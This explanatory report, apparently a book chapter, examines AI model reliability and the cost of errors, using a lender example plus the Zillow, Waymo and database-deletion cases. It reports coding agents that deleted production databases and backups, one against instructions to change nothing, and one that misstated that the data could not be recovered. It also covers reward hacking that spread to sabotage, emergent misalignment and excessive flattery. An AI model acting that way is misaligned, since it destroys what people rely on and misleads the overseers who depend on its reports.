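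### Incomplete instructions

The lender had one meaning of "irregular income" in mind, but the instruction allows three: income that varies from month to month, income that stops for part of the year, or income from several employers. A teacher paid in ten equal monthly instalments a year has irregular income only in the second sense. An underspecified pipeline has a similar problem because several models pass its test equally well.

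Sending the same request several times, and clarifying the instruction if the answers conflict, seems a sensible check. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this check on programming tasks in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B to write each program up to 25 times, and treated two programs as following the same interpretation of the task if they returned the same results on a set of test inputs.

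One task was to return the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. All of these programs were wrong, because the task's tests required the largest whole number.

Across ten attempts at each task, the models' programs reflected a single wrong reading in 10% to 16% of tasks in MBPP, a collection of simple programming problems, and in 18% to 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, which contains harder competition problems. Researchers generally regard both collections as well specified. Richter and Papadakis also used versions of MBPP with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. The programs then varied more on average, but they still reflected a single wrong reading in 23% to 55% of tasks.

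More attempts help only up to a point. To conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the next attempt will differ with a probability of at most ε, a user needs this many attempts that all agree:

k = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the chance that the next answer differs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 matching answers. Repeating the question tests only whether the model is consistent, so it cannot reveal a wrong reading that the model returns every time.

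Clarifying questions had the same weakness. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs conflicted, and a second model answered in the user's place. This raised the success rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% for the original descriptions. In 23% of tasks, the model produced a wrong final program without asking any questions.

The exact rates may not apply to business instructions, because other researchers had introduced the flaws artificially, the tasks were short Python programs, and stronger models have since appeared. On LiveCodeBench, incomplete descriptions hardly changed the rate, perhaps because the tasks included examples of correct results. Even so, the lender should not take agreement between answers as evidence that its instruction was clear. It needs cases, such as the teacher's, for which it has already decided the right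 answer.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score zᵢ for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At temperature zero, the software picks that token, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

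Hosted models can vary even then, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Vendors process requests from many customers in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the service is, and it can change the order of additions inside the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also lists variable scheduling of calculations on the chips as a cause. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher. All later text then builds on a different word, and an agent may take a different action.

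An organisation that runs a model itself may be able to avoid this. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that small models they ran on their own equipment gave exactly reproducible results at temperature zero. Customers of a shared service have less control. Vendors often do not let them set the temperature of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer.

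Average scores do not show most of this variation. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on 1,540 questions at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permissions, found that the score from a single run differed from the five-run average by about 3 percentage points. In a small additional test with 15 pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same outcome in all five runs for only 80% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus for 93%.

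A pass-or-fail result can hide differences between an agent's runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed 50 simulated hospital tasks five times each with two small open models, which could order tests, medication and referrals. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 tasks, the runs differed in a medical code, a recorded value or a dose. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as "fail". The larger model passed only 18% of its runs, and commercial agents probably vary less.

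### Fifteen agents, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of such variation in commercial models. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest.

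Each agent attempted every task five times. The outcome consistency of an agent is

C = (1/N) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here N is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if its attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten of the lender's customer requests five times each, and both succeed in 60% of attempts. Agent A always succeeds on the same six requests and always fails on the other four, so its consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds in three of five attempts at every request, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The lender can send the four kinds of request that agent A fails on to its staff. Agent B could fail on any request, so the staff would have to check everything it does.

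Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Measure | Range across the 15 agents | Most accurate agent (80% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 76%–96% | 90% |
| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 81%–100% | 100% |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
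| Ability to rank successes above failures (AUC) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 67%–99% | 99% |

When an agent attempts each task five times, two attempts disagree on an average of 0.625 × (1 − C) of the tasks, which is 8% for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent. An early version of the study reported much lower consistency because its formula gave zero to every task on which the attempts did not all agree. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula after readers noticed the error.

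They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. They define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

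The table from Princeton University is more favourable for outcome consistency alone. The four most accurate agents, which solved 75% to 80% of tasks, had the four highest consistency scores. The least accurate agent came fifth because it failed so regularly, so consistency is useful to a buyer only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having a model rewrite each instruction five times with the same meaning, adding the typing errors and abbreviations that real users produce. Some agents lost almost a quarter of their accuracy. By contrast, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when a fifth of their tool calls ran into simulated faults. The lender might therefore have more trouble with how its customers phrase requests than with an unstable database connection.

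An AI judge also searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as skipped identity checks or unauthorised changes to a booking. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in τ-bench. Such errors matter to a lender even when rare.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. They acknowledge that other software could produce different results, that the AI judge can make mistakes, and that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. τ-bench has 26 tasks, so each accounts for almost 4% of an agent's score on that benchmark.

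### Will more capable models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would be a side issue for a perfectly accurate agent, since an agent that succeeds every time is also perfectly consistent, but they consider current agents far from perfect accuracy. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. With 100,000 applications a year, the lender would have 1,000 errors at 99% accuracy, 100 at 99.9% and one at 99.999%.

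They doubt that language-model agents are on course for such figures, but give reasons why they might be wrong. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They expect slower progress, because each tenfold reduction in failures may be as hard as the one before.

Stronger models have appeared since the study, and one newer experiment supports the more optimistic view. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed the causes of faults, with three runs per case. The stronger model, Sol, mainly improved on the weaker one, Luna, by solving cases more consistently. The share of cases with a mixture of right and wrong answers fell from 32% to 36% with Luna to 7% or 8% with Sol, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

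Sol was less consistent on a different task. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same data several times and answered yes or no each time on whether returns were predictable. Sol's three runs conflicted in 15% of the samples with no real pattern and 30% of those with a weak one. Across both kinds of sample, pairs of runs disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. With only 20 samples of each kind, the differences between the models are uncertain.

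*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task and found that consistency depended on both the agent and the type of task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, solved each task either every time or never. On one type of task, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts. A more capable model can thus make results steadier, but the lender cannot tell from a test on other requests how steady the results will be on its own.

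### Confidence scores as a warning

Inconsistent answers would do less harm if the model reported low confidence in the doubtful ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which tasks will fail. The AUC of the confidence scores measures how well they separate successes from failures.

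Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Anthropic's, were better calibrated. The models' ability to separate successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent had an average AUC of 0.54, hardly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Newer experiments show that calibration depends strongly on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on those questions when the evidence was easy to find, and slightly overconfident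 when irrelevant material surrounded the evidence.

The gap between predicted and actual success was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine of the conjectures, or 10%. The selection probably widened the gap, because choosing problems with high estimates favours overestimates.

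The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model resolved 24% of the conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 7% of the others. An organisation could use such scores to decide which cases staff should check first, but not to predict how many answers will be wrong.

Models are also often overconfident when they estimate their chances of success before starting a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on command-line tasks, by 13 to 38 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. If the lender wants to approve documents automatically above a confidence threshold, it has to derive that threshold from its own cases.

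### Changes made by the vendor

When a vendor updates a model that the lender rents, the effect is similar to the lender retraining its own model with a new seed, except that the vendor chooses when it happens. Many applicants may get a different result even if accuracy stays the same.

In an early study of how model updates affect outputs, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

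Critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a change in the model's usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" looked like a collapse in accuracy. The formatting marks did not make the code worse either. But a company's software would still have broken if it ran the answers directly.

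Later cases had other causes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company's standard tests had not revealed the problem. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server.

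Many vendors let customers stay on a date-stamped version of a model. This gives the lender time to test the next version, but only until the vendor retires the old one. It does not protect the lender from faults in the vendor's infrastructure. A higher benchmark score does not guarantee that the new version is more reliable, since Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy on the GAIA benchmark could rise without any gain in reliability.

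### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Organisations can adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The lender might use several thousand of its past replies to customers so that the model adopts the same tone.

The result of fine-tuning a language model depends partly on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that they had measured. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each variant to reliably detect even their largest effect, which was 6.3 points. All three models learned to reason in Greek, so checking only for that behaviour would not have identified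 the weak one.

The random seed used in training may matter most when a language model predicts rare words or words that carry content, such as nouns. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from scratch and found the greatest differences in these predictions. The models were much smaller than commercial systems, and the larger ones grew more alike late in training, so the differences may be smaller in commercial systems.

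Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on ordinary questions and answers, from which earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety. When sent 440 harmful requests, every fine-tuned version complied substantially more often than the original. In the most variable case, the model complied with 73% of the requests when trained with one random seed and 82% with another.

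To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance then rose much less, so the new content probably caused more of the original rise than the training procedure did. A lender that fine-tunes a model for tone and then tests only its tone would miss the rise in compliance.

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so it depended on the apparent purpose of the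 answers as well as on the code itself.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on examples of risky financial advice, even when the models were very small. OpenAI researchers linked the effect to patterns inside the model that are also active when it processes text about morally dubious characters, and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training also became more likely to sabotage other work. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of this spread to other behaviour.

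An organisation is unlikely to train a model only on bad advice, but Fraser and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small percentage of harmful examples weakened a model's safeguards. If the lender's past replies include some from an employee who misled customers about fees, the fine-tuned model could learn to mislead customers as well as copy the employee's tone.

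## How a wrong prediction becomes a loss for the organisation

A wrong prediction causes no loss until someone acts on it. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 2% probability of default when the true figure is 10%. The error matters only if it moves the applicant below the cut-off, so that the lender approves a loan it would otherwise have refused. The loan puts $10,000 at risk, and the lender stays exposed until the borrower has repaid. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses $6,000. Meanwhile, the model keeps underestimating the risk of similar applicants until someone notices and stops using it.

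### A formula for the loss

For errors that are frequent and of similar size, the expected loss is

L = n · Δe · c · t

Here n is the number of decisions per period, Δe the added error rate, c the cost per error and t the number of periods before detection. The lender approves 5,000 loans a month. If an additional 1% of them default at a cost of $6,000 each, the loss grows by $300,000 a month. It reaches $0.9 million if the lender finds the error after three months and $3.6 million if it takes a year.

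If the loss is proportional to both the size of an error and how long it lasts, an error of one percentage point that lasts a year costs as much as an error of four points that lasts three months. Large errors are usually easier to notice, so a small one can last longer and cost more.

The formula assumes that the bad decisions stop on the day of detection, which requires someone to know how to stop them. ISACA, a professional association, polled 681 IT and business professionals in Europe. Of these, 59% did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 21% thought half an hour would be enough, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*. In half an hour the lender makes a few loans, but a company that handles 10,000 payments a minute processes 300,000.

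The cost of an error also depends on its direction. If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan, one default cancels the profit from 12 good loans. A wrong refusal costs only $500 and never appears among the defaults, so a lender that counts only defaults will think an overcautious model is doing well.

Errors that are both rare and severe need separate treatment. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, and each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a mistake that costs $2 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a month, but in about nine months out of ten the actual loss is zero. A trial on 1,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of including even one such mistake.

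### One error in every decision

Before the lender had a model, it might have employed 50 loan officers, each responsible for 1,200 loans a year. Suppose each officer misjudged the default rate by one percentage point, at random too high or too low. Most of these errors would cancel. The typical error in the lender's total would be 1/√50 of a point, or 0.14 points, which is about $0.5 million a year. If a single model makes all the decisions and is wrong by one point, no other errors offset it, and the budget is off by $3.6 million.

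Over many years, both arrangements could have an average error of zero, but the results with the model would vary seven times as much. Making more loans does not help, because a shared error grows in proportion to the number of loans, while independent errors shrink relative to the total. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's disadvantage, since officers who share a manager and a rule book also share some mistakes.

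### When competitors make the same mistake

Firms that buy the same model, or models built from the same data, can make the same errors. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021 using the example of two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

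Each firm may gain by adopting the algorithm, yet the people they hire can be worse on average if both adopt it. Both firms then use the same ranking, so the second firm to choose gets the applicant ranked second, and both overlook anyone whom the algorithm ranks too low. If the firms ranked applicants independently, the second might find a good applicant whom the first had underrated.

Experiments suggest that models from different vendors share more errors than a buyer might expect. In 2023, Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial services that classify text, images and speech. They found some cases that every available service got wrong. Individual services improved over time, but this rarely reduced the number of these shared failures. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both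 wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

This weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 forged payslips a year, and each of two models misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, 10 forgeries pass both checks. If the second model misses 60% of the forgeries that the first one missed, 60 pass. At $6,000 each, the loss rises from $60,000 to $360,000, although each model's test score is unchanged.

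### Customers who take the errors in their favour

A model's errors can balance out over all its predictions and still cost money, because the other party to a transaction decides which offers to accept. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose a company uses a model to make cash offers for homes, and half the offers are $20,000 too high while the other half are $20,000 too low. All the sellers with high offers accept, but only a fifth of those with low offers do.

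Out of 100 offers, the company then buys 50 homes for $20,000 too much and ten for $20,000 too little. It overpays by $800,000 on 60 homes, or $13,300 per home. In general, if the error is d in either direction, and shares a and b of sellers accept the high and low offers, the average overpayment is

d · (a − b) / (a + b)

A held-out test would not reveal this cost, because it covers all homes, for which the average error is zero, while the company buys only the homes whose owners accept its offer. Lowering every offer by $13,300 would not solve the problem. The high offers would still be $6,700 above the home's value, and the low ones would be $33,300 below it. If sellers then rejected all the low offers, the company would overpay by $6,700 on every home it bought.

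The lender has the same problem when borrowers compare prices. Suppose five lenders each estimate an applicant's default risk, each estimate is equally likely to be one percentage point too high or too low, and the errors are independent. The lender with the lowest estimate offers the lowest interest rate and gets the customer. At least one of the five estimates will be too low in 31 of 32 cases, so the winning lender underestimates the risk by 0.94 points on average. If all 60,000 of its borrowers shopped around like this, the lender would lose $3.4 million a year more than it had budgeted, even though its estimates were right on average across all applicants.

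If all five lenders used the same model, they would make the same errors for each applicant, and borrowers could not pick out the most mistaken lender. But a model that underrated a whole group of borrowers would cause losses at all five lenders at the same time. An organisation choosing between a common model and its own is therefore partly choosing between these two risks.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a service called Zillow Offers that bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. On November 2, 2021, it announced that it would close the service (Zillow Group, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.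 Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes* put the workforce at more than 6,400, so roughly 1,600 people would lose their jobs.

The company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. If spread over all the homes bought that quarter, the write-down comes to about $31,000 per home. At about 3,200 purchases a month, each additional month before the company detected its pricing errors would have cost about $100 million. A firm that resells homes slowly also learns about such errors slowly, because it has to sell a home to find out what it was worth.

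Zillow's losses continued after it recognised the problem. It stopped making new offers in late October, but most of the further losses it forecast were on homes it had yet to buy, presumably under contracts it had already signed. In the formula, t kept increasing for weeks after detection.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting. He said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected, and that a larger operation would make its earnings too volatile. His explanation is plausible because the pricing model had to predict what a home would sell for months later, and prices had risen exceptionally fast during the pandemic. If the model assumed too much further growth, it would have overestimated the sale prices of thousands of homes.

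Adverse selection probably made matters worse. Bill Wheaton, a housing economist at MIT, told NPR that owners know about a home's defects and the local market, while Zillow did not. He said that the owners who sell to such a company tend to be those whose homes are hard to sell, and compared them to people who buy health insurance because they are already ill. According to the same report, economists consider pricing algorithms more accurate where there are thousands of similar homes than where homes vary more.

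Managers' decisions also contributed to the loss. Revenue from Zillow Offers had grown from $186 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $1.17 billion a year later, so the same percentage error in prices cost about six times as much. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had set out earlier that year to buy more homes faster, in an effort called Project Ketchup. Shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that the company had raised offers above the prices its algorithm produced. If that is correct, some of the overpayment resulted from company policy rather than the algorithm's predictions.

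Zillow's announcement also points to a cause that a better price model would not have fixed. The company did not have enough capacity to renovate and resell homes, which pushed sales into the next quarter and kept its money exposed to price changes for longer.

Opendoor, Zillow's largest rival, faced the same market and kept buying homes, which suggests that Zillow's losses in 2021 were avoidable. But Opendoor lost more than $900 million in the third quarter of 2022, after the housing market weakened, so the business is risky even for a company that priced better in 2021.

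Most likely, forecasting errors started the losses, and decisions about volume, price and capacity made them so large. The public figures do not show how much each contributed. They also do not show whether the model was over-fitted, underspecified or affected by a data shift, although a shift fits the timing best.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a car tried to pass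 a police traffic break there. The department called the repeated intrusions an imminent hazard to public safety.

It was the second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the cars then entered construction zones again. The organisation therefore remains exposed to loss until a correction works, which may be long after it has detected the error and tried to fix it.

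Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued, at more than half a million a week. Technopolis News reports that California's restrictions will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The order also covers testing, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), so Waymo cannot use driverless trips on the state's freeways to show that a new correction works.

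All this happened to a company with a very good average safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) cites Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Independent research supports the general picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, examined about 50 million miles of driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. But the advantage varied by city, with a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo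 vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

An average crash rate can almost completely hide a specific fault. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once in 100,000 miles and wrongly enters it half the time. Over 50 million miles, it would make 250 intrusions. If one in a hundred ends in a crash, the crash rate rises from 1.28 to 1.33 per million miles, a change nobody would notice. The intrusions are still a serious danger to workers behind the barriers, and a regulator can reasonably act before anyone is hurt.

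The loss was also out of proportion to the number of errors. Freeway coverage under a permit is all or nothing, so Waymo lost an entire line of business in the state over a handful of intrusions. Its decision to pause elsewhere makes sense if all its cars use much the same software, because a fault seen in Burlingame could then recur in Phoenix.

The technical cause is not established. Temporary lanes and barriers differ from ordinary roads, so data shift is an obvious possible cause. But the cars may equally have recognised the closure and chosen the wrong route, or lacked up-to-date information about it.

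### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete a company's production database, which holds the data for its live service, and all the backups, according to *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026). The agent used a credential error and an access token that nobody had checked, and it could act without human approval.

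Monitoring does little against a nine-second error, because the loss is complete before anyone can read the alert. The safeguards that could have reduced the loss had to be in place beforehand: a token with narrower permissions, an approval step for deletions, and a backup that the agent could not reach.

In an earlier case, a similar error caused a much smaller loss because the data could be restored from a backup. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent's messages stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

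It is unclear why the agent in the April case issued the command. It may have misread an incomplete instruction or made an arbitrary choice that it would not have repeated in another run of the same task. Mills's account is second-hand and inconsistent about who recorded the incident. Mills names the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, in one place and Britain's AI Security Institute in another. Organisations can learn more from the missing safeguards than from guessing about the model, because those safeguards would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

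Mills reports that the AI Incident Database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, and that the largest category was agents acting on outside systems without permission. These numbers cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they depend on how many agents are in use, which nobody counts, and on how many organisations make their failures public.

### Six kinds of loss

The same error can cause several kinds of loss, and each grows for different reasons:

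| Kind of loss | Example at the lender | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Additional defaults on loans that the model scored too favourably | Number of loans before the lender corrects the model |
| Interruption | The lender closes online applications while developers repair the model | Lost business per day and length of the closure |
| Customer redress | Refunds to customers whom a chatbot misinformed about fees | Number of customers, plus the cost of finding them |
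| Regulatory | A fine or a ban on automated approvals | The regulator's judgement of the fault and of the lender's controls |
| Reputational | Fewer applications after press reports | Publicity, which may have little to do with the number of errors |
| Wasted staff attention | Investigators check false fraud alarms | Number of false alarms and time spent on each |

Zillow lost money through a write-down, while a regulatory decision led to an interruption of Waymo's service. The company whose database was deleted must also have had its service interrupted, and any customers whose data was in it may have had a claim for redress.

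Organising redress can cost more than the redress itself. Suppose the lender's chatbot gave 2,000 customers the wrong information about a $40 fee. The refunds come to $80,000. If the lender has to review 50,000 conversations at $5 each to find those customers, the search costs $250,000. A lender that had recorded which version of the model answered each customer could search far fewer conversations.

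Reputational losses are the hardest to measure. Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter on the day after the announcement, but that fall reflected the expected losses, the end of a growth plan and any loss of trust in its forecasts. To measure reputational loss separately, an organisation would have to compare its customer numbers with those of similar firms that had no incident.

The time staff waste on false alarms rarely appears in the accounts, because the organisation would have paid their salaries anyway. In the earlier payment company example, 980 of 1,140 fraud alarms were false after fraud became rarer. At 15 minutes each, the false alarms take up 245 hours of investigators' time for every 10,000 payments. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar effect at Michigan, where staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. People who see mostly false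 alarms may also begin to ignore the correct ones, which is a greater danger than the lost time.

### How often organisations report failures

Surveys are the main source of figures on how common such failures are. *The cost of AI failure*, an October 2026 study by the British standards body BSI, found that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), published in November, repeats the figure and describes a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets, but does not state that the 75% comes from that poll.

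The number is less dramatic than it sounds, because a large organisation has many chances to fail. If it runs 20 AI systems and each has a 7% chance of at least one failure in a year, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

The 75% figure could therefore be true even if the systems mostly work, and it does not measure how much the failures cost. BSI also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it publishes an AI management standard and certifies companies to it.

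IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) covers incidents that reached the top of the organisation. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the survey included 3,221 executives at employers with at least 1,000 staff in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also notes that the results are executives' reports, not an audit of failures.

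Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026) comes closest to wrong predictions, because it covers wrong answers and actions. Kroll (2026), a risk consultancy, asked about security incidents, and the survey in Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) covered only major security incidents.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
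| IBM | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | 80% |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI in the past two years | 76% |
| BSI | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| Paligo | Materially wrong AI answers or actions at least once a month | 70% |
| Business Today | A major AI-related security incident in the past year | 30% |

The choice of question affects the result. The Munich Eye's *German companies unprepared for AI-based cyber attacks* describes a survey of about 500 companies in Germany on cyberattacks connected with AI, in which only one company in six reported an incident. An association of technical inspectors sponsored the survey with the country's cybersecurity agency, which is also called BSI but has no connection with the British body.

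These surveys report the cost of incidents less often than the number. Kroll reports that 27% of organisations had costs above $1 million from AI-related security incidents. It also found that 89% of organisations with very low security maturity had suffered an incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. This may be because good security prevents incidents, but Kroll sells security advice, and organisations may rate their own maturity lower after an incident.

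The lender cannot use any of these percentages to estimate Δe or c in its loss formula. They mix stolen data and misused tools with wrong predictions, and respondents who know that a model gave a wrong answer seldom know whether over-fitting, underspecification or data shift caused it. The lender would learn more from its own records if it logged each known error, its cost and the number of decisions the model had made before anyone noticed.

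## Testing and strengthening a model before release

A fault that adds one percentage point to the default rate can cost the lender $3.6 million if the lender finds it only after a year of lending, while finding it before release takes some staff time and computing. A held-out test measures only average performance on familiar kinds of cases, so the lender needs further checks before it lets a model make any decisions.

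### A release procedure

The lender could work through six steps:

| Step | What the lender does | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Writes down how the model must behave, with numbers | A requirement that nobody can test |
| 2. Check for leakage | Traces each input to the moment when the lender learns its value | An input that arrives after the application |
| 3. Test on fresh data | Scores the finished model once on recent loans that played no part in development | An error above the limit |
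| 4. Retrain | Repeats the pipeline with several random seeds | Held-out scores that vary widely |
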